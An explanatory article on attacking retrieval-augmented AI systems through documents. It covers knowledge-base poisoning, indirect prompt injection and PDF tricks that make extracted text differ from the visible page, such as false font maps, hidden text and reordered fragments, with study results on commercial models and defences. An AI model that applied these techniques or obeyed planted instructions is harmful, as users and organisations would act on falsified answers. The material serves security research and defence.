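# Attacks on retrieval-augmented AI systems through PDFs, images and tables

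## How does a PDF, a screenshot or a table reach the model?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches items relevant to a question from a collection of documents and adds them to a language model's input. The model can then use material that wasn't in its training data, such as a company's contracts or this week's price list. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about today's stock price, which a model without retrieval may answer confidently but wrongly because its training data ends at an earlier date.

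A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system retrieves material from a collection called its knowledge base. In many organisations, the knowledge base holds PDFs, scans, screenshots, spreadsheets and pictures as well as plain text, and software has to convert each of these files before a model can use it. Attacks through such files exploit this conversion. Someone who can get a file into the knowledge base may cause the system to deliver false content, or instructions that the model then follows, even if the file looks normal to anyone who opens it. Researchers first developed attacks on knowledge bases using plain text, and most of the vocabulary comes from that work.

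### From a file to an answer

*Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) divides a RAG system's work into an offline phase, when the system indexes its documents, and an online phase, when it answers a query.

The offline phase, also called ingestion, covers everything that happens to a file between its arrival and its entry in the index. Software converts the file, usually to text, and splits the result into passages, because a whole document would be too long and cover too many subjects to match against a short question. An embedding model then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for similar passages. A database stores the embeddings along with the passages.

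When a user asks a question, the system turns the question into an embedding as well. The retriever, the component that does the searching, gives every passage a score:

s(q, d) = sim(E(q), E(d))

Here q is the question, d is a passage, E is the embedding model and sim is a measure of similarity, commonly the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, treated as vectors. Some retrievers use one encoder for questions and another for passages. The retriever returns the k passages with the highest scores. The system adds them to the model's input alongside the question, and the model generates its answer from the whole input.

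In *FATHOMS-RAG*, Hildebrand, Taylor and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline that they consider representative of a basic text-only system. It splits documents into 1,024-character passages that overlap by 200 characters, and retrieves three passages per question. The model therefore answers from about 3,000 characters, roughly a page of print, however large the knowledge base is. An attacker who controls one of the three passages has written about a third of the text the model answers from.

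### One invoice page, four routes

Suppose that a supplier, Harrow Pumps, emails a one-page invoice as a PDF to a company whose accounts department uses a RAG assistant. Typed text at the top gives the supplier's address in a left-hand column and the payment terms in a right-hand column. In a lower corner is a scanned rubber stamp with the word DISPUTED, which a clerk added to the file as a picture. Between them stands a price table:

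| Item | Qty | Unit price | Discount | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump seal | 40 | 12.50 | | 500.00 |
| Filter | 12 | 85.00 | 20.00 | 1,000.00 |
| Total | | | | 1,500.00 |

There are four common ways of getting this page into an index.

The cheapest is to extract the text that the file already contains. A PDF consists largely of instructions to draw particular characters at particular points on a page. An extractor collects those characters from the file's internal structure without looking at the displayed page, and it has to work out for itself which of them form a word, a line or a column. (A PDF can carry tags that mark headings, tables and reading order, but many PDFs have none.)

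On the invoice, the typed words and figures normally come out exact, because the extractor copies character codes instead of recognising shapes. Their order is less reliable. An extractor that reads across the page line by line will merge the two columns at the top and return "Harrow Pumps Ltd Payment within 12 Dock Road 30 days of receipt", while another may keep the columns apart. The stamp is lost because the file stores it as a picture, which contains no character codes. An assistant that works from this index will report 1,500.00 as payable, because the index has no record that a clerk disputed the bill.

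Hildebrand and colleagues measured how such losses affect answers. They wrote 93 questions on eight AI research papers and scored each answer from 0 to 1 by the share of required phrases it contained. With their text-only pipeline, six open models (three sizes of Gemma 3, two of GPT-OSS, and Llama 3.3 70B) scored between 0.36 and 0.63 on questions that could be answered from text alone, between 0.08 and 0.23 on questions about tables, and between 0.07 and 0.29 on questions about images. The models differed widely in how often they declined to answer. On image questions, the larger GPT-OSS model declined more than half the time, and 36% of its answers were statements of fact that lacked at least one required phrase, compared with 86% for the smallest Gemma model. Content lost during ingestion can thus lead to a plausible wrong answer, which a user will find harder to notice than a refusal.

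### How a table becomes a line of text

Hildebrand and colleagues write that their text-only pipeline ignored tables. Extractors do usually return the characters of a typed table, so the word may refer to the loss of its grid, which is serious enough. A language model that takes only text receives a single sequence, whereas in a table the position of a number gives the number its meaning. Software has to flatten the table, i.e. write its cells one after another. Row by row, the table on the invoice becomes:

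> Item Qty Unit price Discount Amount Pump seal 40 12.50 500.00 Filter 12 85.00 20.00 1,000.00 Total 1,500.00

The extracted text doesn't show that the discount cell was empty. The row for pump seals now has three figures for four numerical headings, and a model that matches them from left to right will read 500.00 as the discount. A model that multiplies 40 by 12.50 will recover the right reading, and capable models often do this, but the line itself doesn't show which heading each figure belongs to. An extractor that reads down the columns instead would put all the quantities first, then all the unit prices, separating every figure from its item.

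Better converters keep some of the table's structure. They can put a separator between cells, so that an empty cell appears as two separators with nothing between them. They can also repeat the column heading with every value ("Item: Pump seal; Qty: 40; Unit price: 12.50; Discount: none; Amount: 500.00"), which takes more characters but lets each row be understood on its own.

Splitting a long table across passages can leave later passages with rows of figures but no headings. An overlap of 200 characters helps only if the headings fall within the last 200 characters before the cut. Rows that consist mostly of figures are also harder to retrieve, because they give the embedding model few words to match against a question. A question about filters may therefore fetch the passage with the payment terms and miss the row with the price.

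### Reading the page from its pixels

Optical character recognition (OCR) reads text from the pixels of an image. For a PDF, the software first renders the page as an image, as a person would see it. A layout model then marks out regions of the image, labels each as running text, table, heading or figure, and puts them in order. The OCR engine reads the characters in each region. For tables, another model may rebuild the rows and columns from the positions of the cells.

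This route can recover the stamp on the invoice if the ink is clear enough, and it has a fair chance of keeping the address separate from the payment terms. But it also introduces errors that extraction does not. The engine may misread a digit in a faint scan, or the stamp may overlap a figure and garble both. If the layout model mistakes the price table for running text, the table still gets flattened. Text that is in the file but invisible on the page is lost because the renderer never draws it.

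Hildebrand and colleagues tested this route with Docling, an open-source document converter, and EasyOCR, an open-source recognition engine. The best score rose from 0.29 to 0.36 on image questions, and from 0.42 to 0.55 on questions that combined text with tables or images from several papers. Scores on table questions did not improve, staying between 0.08 and 0.23. It is hard to say how much OCR contributed to these results. The Docling pipeline used metadata attached to the question to select whole documents rather than short passages, and gave the model up to 15,000 characters of each. Scores on text-only questions also rose, to 0.78 at best. OCR should add little there, so the extra context may explain the gain. The 15,000-character limit may also explain the poor results on tables, since research papers tend to print their results tables well after that point.

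A third route uses a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and writes text. During ingestion the system sends each figure or page to the VLM with a request to describe it, and indexes the description as if it were a passage of the document. The VLM might describe the stamp as "a red rectangular stamp reading DISPUTED", which would serve the accounts department well, or only as "a company stamp", which would leave out the word the department needs. Its description of the price table may give the two items and the total but omit the unit prices. Because the index holds the description instead of the picture, it lacks whatever the VLM left out and includes whatever it made up. Unless the system also keeps a link to the original picture, the model that later writes the answer cannot check the description against it.

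A fourth route, page-image retrieval (mostly called visual document retrieval in the literature), skips conversion to text. The system renders each page as an image and cuts it into small patches, and a vision-language encoder computes either one embedding for the whole page or one for each patch. The retriever matches the text of a question directly against these embeddings. When it retrieves the invoice page, the system can pass the image to a VLM, which reads it at query time. The image still contains the stamp, the columns and the table's grid, but how much of them the VLM can read depends on the image's resolution and the model's visual ability.

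Qiao, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Insights into Visual Document Retrieval with Late Interaction*, compared retrieval from OCR text and from page images on the same ten datasets. They used nDCG@5, a score out of 100 that is higher when the right page ranks near the top of the first five results. The retriever ColQwen2 averaged 77.5 on OCR text and 88.0 on page images. On some datasets, nearly all of the difference comes from figures. ColQwen2 scored 38.2 on text and 86.0 on images for a dataset drawn from research papers, but 92.0 and 94.9 for government documents. Qiao and colleagues had fine-tuned their retrievers for visual documents, which may favour the images. Even so, a simpler retriever, BiQwen2, scored only 62.5 on page images, while GTE-Qwen2, a large text retriever without such training, scored 72.1 on OCR text. The benchmark tests whether the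 retriever finds the page, not whether a model then reads it correctly.

Hildebrand and colleagues report that four commercial systems that accept images (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, all since superseded) scored between 0.77 and 0.92 on table questions and between 0.64 and 0.86 on image questions, far above either open pipeline. The vendors do not disclose how their services process an uploaded file, so the higher scores may not be due to page images alone.

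For the invoice, the four routes compare as follows.

| Route | Typed text | Stamp | Price table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting the file's text | Exact characters; columns may run together | Dropped | Characters kept, grid lost |
| OCR with layout analysis | Read from pixels, with occasional errors; order depends on the detected layout | Read if legible | Rows and columns rebuilt, sometimes wrongly |
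| Description by a VLM | Often summarised | Described in the VLM's words, or passed over | Summarised; single values may vanish |
| Indexing the page image | Kept as pixels until a model reads it | Kept as pixels | Kept with its layout, if the resolution suffices |

Real systems often mix these routes. A converter may extract typed text, use OCR for scanned pages, and send figures to a VLM. The index can then contain several conflicting versions of one invoice, and the retriever has no rule for preferring the version that matches the page.

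### Who can put a document in the knowledge base

Someone attacking a RAG system needs to get material into its collection. This is often easy, because most collections are meant to take in new documents.

Insiders have the most direct access. An employee who may upload to the company's shared drive can add a file or alter an existing one. Outside senders come next: suppliers, customers, job applicants and anybody else whose mail the organisation routinely files. Harrow Pumps can get its invoice indexed without a break-in because the accounts department asked for it. The third group is people who write web pages that a crawler, a program that collects pages automatically, will pick up. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) mention malicious edits to Wikipedia, fake news and purpose-built websites. They cite an earlier estimate, which they call conservative, that an attacker could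 maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common software risks. Its *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* (2025) names insiders and unverified data providers among the sources of poisoned data. In its example of an attack, a job applicant hides an instruction in a résumé.

Arzanipour and colleagues instead classify attackers by their access to the models and their knowledge of the data. The weakest attacker can only send queries and see the answers, while the strongest can inspect the models and knows some or all of the documents. This scheme is useful for attacks that steal information from the knowledge base. For attacks that add content to it, write permission matters more, and Harrow Pumps has that permission without any access to the models.

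### False facts and planted instructions

Knowledge-base poisoning means adding or altering items in the collection to change the system's answers. In the formal definition by Arzanipour and colleagues, the system retrieves from the union of the original collection D and the set of poisoned documents P, and the attack succeeds for a query if the system retrieves at least one document from P.

PoisonedRAG sets a stricter test, in which the attacker chooses target questions and a target answer for each, and the attack succeeds on a question only if the model gives that answer. In the example illustrated in the USENIX Security version (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025), the question is who runs OpenAI and the target answer is Tim Cook. The knowledge base holds a correct sentence about Sam Altman, and the attacker adds a text with the false claim that Tim Cook has held the post since 2024. The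 retriever fetches the false text, and the model repeats the claim.

Zou and colleagues derive two conditions from this goal that a poisoned text must meet. The retrieval condition is that the text must be among the k passages the retriever returns for the target question, so its embedding has to be close to the question's. The generation condition is that the text must lead the model to the target answer once it is in the input. Zou and colleagues make this condition precise by requiring the text to produce the target answer when it is the only passage in the input. They reason that such a text will probably still work alongside other passages, but this heuristic can fail if those passages contradict the poisoned text clearly enough.

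The two conditions can conflict. A text that only repeats the question would score very well with the retriever but give the model no answer to copy. Zou and colleagues address this by first writing a part that contains the false answer, then a part that makes the whole text more similar to the question without changing that answer.

Their attacker cannot read the knowledge base and can neither inspect nor query the language model. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the retriever's parameters, which is realistic whenever an operator uses a published retriever, as NVIDIA's ChatRTX does by default. In the black-box setting, the attacker cannot even query the retriever. (Arzanipour and colleagues, by contrast, let their black-box attacker query the system freely.) With five poisoned texts for each target question in a collection of 2,681,468 clean ones, the black-box attack still produced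 the target answer for 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, a standard set of real search queries. Five rival methods stayed below 70%. The tests covered eight language models, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, which newer models have since replaced.

A large collection offers hardly any protection, because the poisoned texts compete only for the few places at the top of the ranking. If a system retrieves three passages, five poisoned texts can fill all three places. Later attacks need fewer texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, limits the attacker to one text per question and reports better results than existing attacks. *One Shot Dominance*, by Chang, Li and colleagues, also reports success with a single poisoned document and criticizes earlier methods for either needing several documents or working only on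 simple questions.

An outside sender may find the retrieval condition even easier to meet. Any question about the Harrow invoice will tend to retrieve it, since its legitimate text already contains the right names and subject, so the supplier can concentrate on the generation condition.

A poisoned text of this kind contains false statements. The other main form of attack, indirect prompt injection, uses commands. Someone other than the model's user places instructions in content that the model will read. This works because a language model receives the user's question and the retrieved passages in one input, and may treat a sentence in a passage as an instruction. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), by Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, introduced the term. In one of its demonstrations, an instruction hidden in the middle of a full Wikipedia article could lead a GPT-4 search application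 to run a particular search query, which would return a second instruction.

The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes poisoning with false facts from indirect injection through a knowledge base by the function of the inserted document, which serves as misleading evidence in the first and carries instructions in the second. It also covers backdoor attacks, in which the malicious behaviour appears only when a particular trigger is present. Poisoning and indirect injection both work only if the system retrieves the inserted document. Zou and colleagues point out that ordinary injection methods do not account for this retrieval condition and therefore do worse in RAG systems.

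In practice the boundary is loose, since one document can contain both a false price and an instruction to ignore all other prices. Practitioners worry more about the instructions. Prompt injection again ranks first in the new edition of OWASP's ten greatest risks for language-model applications, published in August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) notes that recorded incidents are still relatively few, so the ranking reflects expert judgement more than a count of losses.

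### Four assumptions of text-only security

The formal accounts of Zou, Arzanipour and Tran all begin with a set of texts or documents that an encoder turns into embeddings, with no conversion step beforehand. This is a fair simplification for a collection of plain text, but it involves four assumptions when the collection contains files like the Harrow invoice.

OWASP advises operators to validate every document before they add it to the knowledge base, which assumes that the reviewer sees what the index will hold. That is true of a plain-text file, but with a PDF the reviewer sees a rendered page, while the index may hold the output of an extractor. In OWASP's résumé example, the instruction is in white letters on a white background, so the recruiter doesn't see it but the model reads it. OWASP recommends extraction tools that "ignore formatting and detect hidden content". These two requirements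 are hard to reconcile, because colour is formatting, and a tool that ignores it cannot tell that the letters were white.

Text-only security also assumes that a harmful payload is text which a filter can scan. Zou and colleagues consider injected instructions less stealthy than false facts, and cite studies in which detectors caught them at a very high rate with few false alarms, but those detectors need a string to examine. The assumption was already doubtful for text, since Greshake and colleagues disguised an instruction by encoding it and had the model decode it. They also misled LLaVA, an early VLM, with an instruction placed in an image, in what they believed to be the first visual prompt injection. If a system indexes page images and passes them to a VLM, there may be no string for a filter to scan at any point between the file's arrival and the answer.

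The assumption that reading order and values survive conversion can also fail. In PoisonedRAG, the falsehood is in the attacker's text, and a fact-checker who had that text could find it. Flattening a table can produce a falsehood from cells that are all correct. No discount of 500.00 from Harrow Pumps appears on the invoice, but the flattened line can be read as showing one. A supplier who knew the company's converter could cause such a misreading by choosing which cells to leave empty.

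The last assumption is that only wording decides what the system retrieves. In the scoring formula above, d is a passage of text, so an attacker who wants a higher score has to change its words. As Tran and colleagues describe it, the white-box version of PoisonedRAG does this with HotFlip, a method that uses the retriever's gradients to choose replacement words. A defender can look for the odd phrases that such methods leave behind. When a VLM describes the pictures, the retriever scores the VLM's words, which the attacker influences through the picture. When the system indexes page images, the score depends on pixels, so typeface, layout and small changes of shade all affect it, and two invoices with identical wording can rank differently for the same question.

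## Can a PDF show the reader one text and the index another?

It can, because a PDF stores the shapes it draws separately from the characters that software copies out of it. For example, Harrow Pumps could send an invoice that shows a total of 1,500.00 on screen and in print, while an extractor reads 4,500.00 from the same file. The clerk who approves the invoice would see the first figure, and the assistant would answer with the second. This difference between the displayed and extracted text is a render–extract mismatch.

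Mismatches also arise by accident. The DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* describes a PDF whose text layer (the characters a user can search and copy) had faults that the visible page did not. Copying the text directly and using a second extraction tool produced the same faults, so they were in the file itself. An attacker creates such a mismatch on purpose and chooses what the extractor will read.

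### How an extractor recovers the characters

The drawing commands for a PDF page form its content stream. A command that draws text names a font, sets a position and supplies a sequence of character codes. The viewer looks up each code in the font and paints the matching glyph, or shape. The codes need not follow any standard numbering of letters. For example, a font that contains only the thirty characters used in an invoice may number them from 1 to 30.

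This is enough for printing. Searching and copying, however, require software to know that the shape with code 7 is a letter R, so extraction follows a path of its own. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, set out the order in which an extractor looks for the answer:

1. The font may contain a ToUnicode map, a table that assigns each code one or more characters in Unicode, the standard numbering of the world's scripts. If the map exists, the extractor uses it.
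2. Without a map, the extractor turns to the font's encoding, which gives each code a glyph name such as "comma" or "seven", and looks up the name in a published list.
3. Without an encoding, the extractor takes the raw code itself as a Unicode number.

The later steps involve guesswork, and different extractors guess differently.

A PDF can also attach replacement text to part of a page through an attribute called ActualText. It exists for accessibility, for example so that a screen reader can pronounce a word whose first letter is an ornamental drawing. Extractors that support the attribute return the replacement text and ignore the original character codes.

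The viewer draws the page without needing the ToUnicode map or ActualText, so a false entry in either one changes the extracted text but not the page's appearance. ISO 32000, the standard that defines PDF, permits this and does not require the displayed and extracted text to match when a document goes to a model. Liu and Ming do not consider the separation between display and extraction a defect, since PDF is older than language models, and search, copying and screen readers all depend on extraction.

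### Earlier attacks with altered fonts

Researchers exploited this separation long before RAG systems were common. In *PDF Mirage*, Markwood, Shen and colleagues (2017) built "masking fonts", which keep the usual meaning of the character codes but swap some of the glyphs. An extractor can then read "network" where the page shows a different word. Their attacks targeted online services that took text directly from PDFs because OCR was too expensive.

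Markwood and colleagues attacked the kind of software that assigns conference papers to reviewers by matching vocabulary. They reproduced the system of INFOCOM, a networking conference, with 114 reviewers and 2,094 of their papers. An author could steer a submission to a chosen reviewer by masking enough of its key words with words from that reviewer's work. They also attacked Turnitin, a plagiarism detector, by storing gibberish that the page displayed as the copied text. A similarity score of zero would have looked suspicious, so they left some of the text unmasked and aimed for a score between 5% and 15%.

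Their attack on search engines comes closest to poisoning a knowledge base. They submitted five well-known papers to Google, Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, masked so that the text layer differed completely from the visible page. All four indexed the files, and the attack then succeeded on all but Google. A document could thus match one set of keywords and show the reader something unrelated. The attacker had met PoisonedRAG's retrieval condition with text that no reader of the page would see.

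Later work on language models includes *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, in which Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used altered fonts to hide instructions in PDFs and web pages. The instructions told the model to pass on either a corporate slogan or a political view. In PDFs, the slogan instructions succeeded in 70% of attempts and the political ones in 63%, compared with 47% and 20% on web pages. Slogan instructions worked 40% of the time near the top of a document and 20% near the bottom. The six models tested included Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, all since replaced.

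Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) tested altered fonts on six platforms in February 2026. Most systems that relied on text extraction returned the wrong text, while those that used OCR read the page correctly. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) applied the same technique to manuscripts that an AI model reviews, and *CrackedPDFs* (2026) cites PDF Mirage as a precedent for prompt injection through PDFs.

### Four families of mismatch

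Liu and Ming searched for such mismatches systematically. They began with the Arlington PDF Model, a machine-readable description of the objects and fields that a PDF may contain. They used a language model to suggest places where two programs might reasonably treat a field differently, and turned these suggestions into 532 groups of test files. They then ran the files through several open-source PDF engines. At least two engines produced different images or text for 154 of the groups, and different text for 72 of those.

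Many of the 72 had the same cause. The researchers merged these and checked that each remaining case displayed reliably, which left 25 mechanisms. They found no close counterpart in earlier work for 14 of them. They do not claim that the list is complete. They sorted the mechanisms into four families.

| Family | Mechanisms | What the page shows | What an extractor may return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic override | 3 | SAFE | FRAUD |
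| Hidden text | 11 | A harmless page | The same page plus an extra paragraph |
| Reading order | 3 | A B C D E F | A C E B D F |
| Font decoding | 8 | ABC | CAB |

Semantic override uses the two declarations described above. In the SAFE and FRAUD example, the page shows a word in normal visible text, and an ActualText attribute gives a different word for it. A false ToUnicode map affects the whole font. If it maps the shape "1" to the character "4", every 1 in that font on the invoice will enter the index as a 4. To change only the total, an attacker therefore needs either a separate font for it or ActualText, which can apply to a single word or character.

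The most familiar techniques hide text from the reader. The letters may be white on a white background, transparent, too small to read, beyond the edge of the page, covered by a later drawing or in a layer that is switched off. A less obvious technique uses the outlines of the letters only as a mask that limits where later drawing can appear, so the letters themselves are not drawn. In every case the character codes remain in the content stream, and an extractor that ignores visibility will return them. Some invisible text is there for a good reason, however. Software that makes scanned documents searchable usually stores the recognised words as an invisible layer over the picture, and an extractor that dropped this layer would return no text.

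Reading-order attacks exploit the fact that a PDF can draw text fragments in any order, because each fragment has its own coordinates. Suppose an invoice shows "Deposit" and "10 days" on one line and "Balance" and "60 days" on the next, but the file draws them in the order "Deposit", "60 days", "Balance", "10 days". An extractor that follows the drawing order will swap the two payment terms, while one that sorts fragments by position will get them right. The sender chooses this order deliberately, unlike the accident of layout that merged the address and payment terms in the previous section.

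Font-decoding attacks exploit the fallback steps. In the ABC example, the font has no ToUnicode map, and its glyph names do not match their shapes. Viewers draw the shapes, but an extractor that relies on the names returns CAB. A check that only tests whether both versions contain the same characters would miss the change. Other attacks of this kind use fonts with very large character sets and incomplete font information. Viewers still display the English text, but some extractors read the codes in pairs and return Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters instead. These methods make it easier for an attacker to corrupt or remove a value than to write a convincing sentence.

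Only the hidden-text family puts words on the page that a person cannot see. In the other three, everything the file draws is visible, and the extracted text is false because of how the extractor identifies or orders what is drawn. A filter that deletes invisible text therefore has no effect on these three. A reader can reveal white letters by selecting them, but looking closely at the page does not expose the other attacks.

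### Soundness and completeness

Liu and Ming define faithful text extraction using two sets of claims. V(D) contains the claims a person can see in document D, and X_e(D) contains the claims in the text that extractor e returns.

- Soundness: X_e(D) contains no material claim that is absent from V(D) or contradicts it.
- Completeness: X_e(D) does not omit any claim in V(D) whose absence would change the outcome of a task.

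A claim is material if adding, removing or contradicting it would change the facts in a summary or the answer to a question. The same two tests apply to a model's output, with the output's claims in place of X_e(D).

A hidden paragraph breaks soundness but not completeness, since all the visible claims remain. A false total on the invoice breaks both, because it replaces 1,500.00 with 4,500.00. Completeness can also fail without an attacker, as it did when the extractor dropped the DISPUTED stamp.

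These definitions tie materiality to a task, which suits an experiment with a fixed set of questions. But a RAG system indexes a document before anyone has asked about it, so its operator cannot yet know whether a missing stamp or a swapped payment term will matter. A check during ingestion therefore has to treat almost every difference as potentially material, or it will miss some material ones.

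### Sixteen PDF programs and seven AI services

The first experiment measured only extraction. Liu and Ming made a single-page PDF for each of the 25 mechanisms, with a harmless marker word or a predictable error that would show whether the mechanism had worked. They ran these PDFs through 16 processing stacks. Ten can display a page and extract its text, so the researchers compared each program's extracted text with its own rendering, first by OCR and then by eye. The other six are pipelines that supply text to other software.

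None of the 16 tools resisted all 25 mechanisms. Adobe Acrobat had the fewest mismatches, 9. Pdfium, the open-source engine in Google's Chrome browser, had the most, 22. Among the six text pipelines, LlamaParse let through 10 mechanisms and PyPDF 20. Docling, which Hildebrand and colleagues used for OCR, let through 18 in its text mode.

Acrobat's low figure is partly due to how the study counts mismatches. Acrobat failed to export the text of several font-decoding files, and Liu and Ming class lost text and errors as availability failures, not mismatches. But a knowledge base is incomplete if a page silently loses a clause, so the figures somewhat understate how often the index would differ from the page.

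False ToUnicode maps misled 7 of the 10 programs that display pages and all 6 text pipelines. ActualText overrides misled 5 of the 10 display programs but none of the pipelines, because the pipelines ignore that attribute. Lack of support for an accessibility feature protected them from this attack, but it would also deprive blind users of text they need.

The second experiment tested whether the false text reached a model's answer. It covered seven commercial services in March 2026, using each vendor's application programming interface (API) for developers. The models were GPT-5.4, Grok 4.2, Kimi K2.6, Qwen-Long, Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3, most of which have since been replaced.

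Some test documents were short news stories, such as one about a public library reopening after repairs, whose extracted text contained different claims from the visible page. The model had to summarise the story in two or three sentences, and the attack succeeded if the summary reported the attacker's claim. Other documents contained a short answer to a question. In one of them, the page showed the review code LARK-27 but the extracted text had three more characters, and the attack succeeded if the model returned the longer code. Some mechanisms suited both tasks, so there were 36 combinations of mechanism and task.

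Each test was run ten times on each service. A service counted as exposed to a mechanism if at least one of the ten attempts succeeded on either task. By this measure, exposure ranged from 12 mechanisms for Gemini 3 to 21 for GPT-5.4.

Counting an attack as successful if it worked once in ten attempts is lenient, but a stricter standard would change the results little. Of the 69 pairs of service and mechanism where the attack succeeded at least once on summaries, 65 had eight or more successes in ten attempts. On questions, 96 of 100 did. With only ten attempts per pair, the true success rates remain uncertain. Even ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as 72%.

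The researchers also ran the same documents without the mechanisms, five times for each of the 36 combinations on each of the seven services. None of these 1,260 control runs produced the attacker's claim or answer, so the false content must have come from the altered files and not from the models inventing or guessing it.

In the question task, the prompt told the model to return only the short answer from the document, so a model that noticed two different codes could not mention this without breaking the instruction. The summary task gave the model more freedom in what it wrote, and the researchers did not count an output as a success if it merely warned about hidden text. Models that accept a false claim without comment in the question task might still point out the discrepancy to a user who asks an open question.

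The payloads were false claims and wrong answers, not commands. Liu and Ming point out that the same mechanisms could carry hidden instructions, but they did not test whether a model would obey them. The figure of 21 out of 25 therefore does not measure how often GPT-5.4 would follow hidden instructions. Xiong and colleagues did test instructions, but on older models, and their rates of 63% and 70% are not comparable with counts of mechanisms.

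The tests also bypassed retrieval, because the researchers gave each document directly to the service. In a RAG system, splitting may cut the false text in two, and the retriever may never fetch the passage that holds it. An attacker can make retrieval more likely by writing the extracted text to match likely questions, as PDF Mirage did with search engines. The text can be as repetitive as retrieval requires, because nobody will read it on the page.

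### A second view of the page does not settle the matter

A model that sees the page image might notice that the extracted text is false, and several vendors already supply both. According to OpenAI's *File inputs*, the API extracts text and page images from a PDF and sends both to any model that can accept images. Anthropic's documentation says its platform also converts each page into an image and provides the extracted text alongside it.

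If these services worked the same way in March, GPT-5.4 received an image of the correct page and still repeated the false extracted text for 21 of the 25 mechanisms, and Sonnet 4.6 did so for 15. Extracted text is easier for a model to quote exactly, and vendors have good reason to include it because it usually supplies small print and long numbers more reliably than an image does. But providing both the text and the image protects the user only if something compares them and acts on any difference.

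### The route to the model changes the result

The same model can receive different text from a file depending on where the user uploads it. When Liu and Ming repeated their tests through the vendors' web chat products, more mechanisms worked in some products and fewer in others.

| Model | Exposed through the API (of 25) | Exposed through web chat (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 18 |
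| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | 14 |
| Qwen | 17 | 13 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 0 |

(The two figures for Qwen come from different models, Qwen-Long and Qwen 3.5, so only the other six rows compare like with like.)

The company hosting a model can also affect which mechanisms work. On GPT-5.4, 21 worked through OpenAI's own API and 17 through Microsoft's Azure cloud. The four that failed on Azure were text beyond the edge of the page, tiny text, text of zero height and one of the reading-order splits. On Sonnet 4.6, the count was 15 through both Anthropic's API and Amazon Bedrock.

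Newer or larger models were not reliably safer. Anthropic's small, medium and large models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7) were exposed to the same 15 mechanisms. OpenAI's count stayed at 21 from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4, then fell to 18 with GPT-5.5, which no longer let through off-page, tiny or zero-height text. Azure had dropped the same three. This pattern suggests a change in the software that prepares the PDF, since better reasoning would be unlikely to block three geometric tricks but not false character maps.

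Running a model on one's own computer gives no protection either. Of two applications for running local models, Ollama passed on false text from 16 mechanisms and LM Studio from 17. The researchers examined the model's input without waiting for an answer, so these counts measure the applications' text extraction and are not strictly comparable with those in the table. LM Studio also timed out on three of the font-decoding files.

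Gemini's web chat looks like the exception. Its count of 0 would make sense if the product rendered each page as an image and read that, because text that exists only in the text layer would never reach the model. Liu and Ming tested how far this held by adding harmless filler pages before the altered page. The count was still 0 of 25 at 40 and 80 pages, but at 120 pages it rose to 21 of 25, including all 3 overrides and all 11 forms of hidden text. The user got no notice that anything had changed.

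The most likely explanation is cost, since processing every page of a long document as an image is expensive, but the researchers could not inspect the service to confirm this. The sender controls the document's length, so an attacker can add an appendix to avoid the safe route used for short files.

Other vendors also publish thresholds. According to Anthropic's *What kinds of documents can I upload to Claude?*, Claude analyses text and visual elements in PDFs of up to 100 pages and only text in those of 101 to 1,000 pages. So Claude reads the text of a longer file without the visual elements that might contradict it. OpenAI's *Optimizing file uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes a limit of 110,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) for a set of uploaded documents. Text beyond the limit goes only to a search index, so the model sees it only if a search retrieves it.

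### What the filters and the scanner catch

OpenDataLoader was the only publicly available extractor in the study that advertised filters against prompt injection in PDFs. In the configuration tested, the filters stopped 3 of the 11 hidden-text mechanisms: tiny text, zero-height text and switched-off layers. They let through white text, transparent text, text beyond the page edge, the false ToUnicode map and two of the reading-order splits.

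Kimi K2.6 appeared to filter hidden text by size. It mostly ignored a separate hidden paragraph in a summary test, but it accepted a hidden suffix of a few characters on the same line as the visible answer. In an invoice, the shorter alteration is more dangerous because one extra digit can change a price.

Liu and Ming built a scanner that checks a PDF's structure, rather than its wording, before the file goes to a model. It looks for constructions that can make the extracted text differ from the visible page, such as replacement text, drawing commands that paint nothing and fonts without a ToUnicode map. The scanner took less than 0.3 seconds per academic paper on average, whereas rendering a paper and reading it by OCR took more than 20 seconds.

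The scanner detected all 25 mechanisms in a self-test, but each rule had been written for the same file used to test it. In a more independent trial, it flagged 5 of 7 samples from an open-source toolkit for PDF prompt injection. It missed one that used document metadata and one that used invisible Unicode characters, neither of which it was designed to detect.

To estimate the rate of false alarms, the researchers scanned 5,000 PDFs from the web and 4,722 papers from security and AI conferences, assuming all of them were harmless. Rules for semantic override flagged 0.46% of the web files and 0.02% of the papers. Rules for hidden text flagged 0.48% and 0.11%. Reading-order rules flagged more, 1.53% and 3.08%, but never with high confidence, because tables and multiple columns are normal in PDFs.

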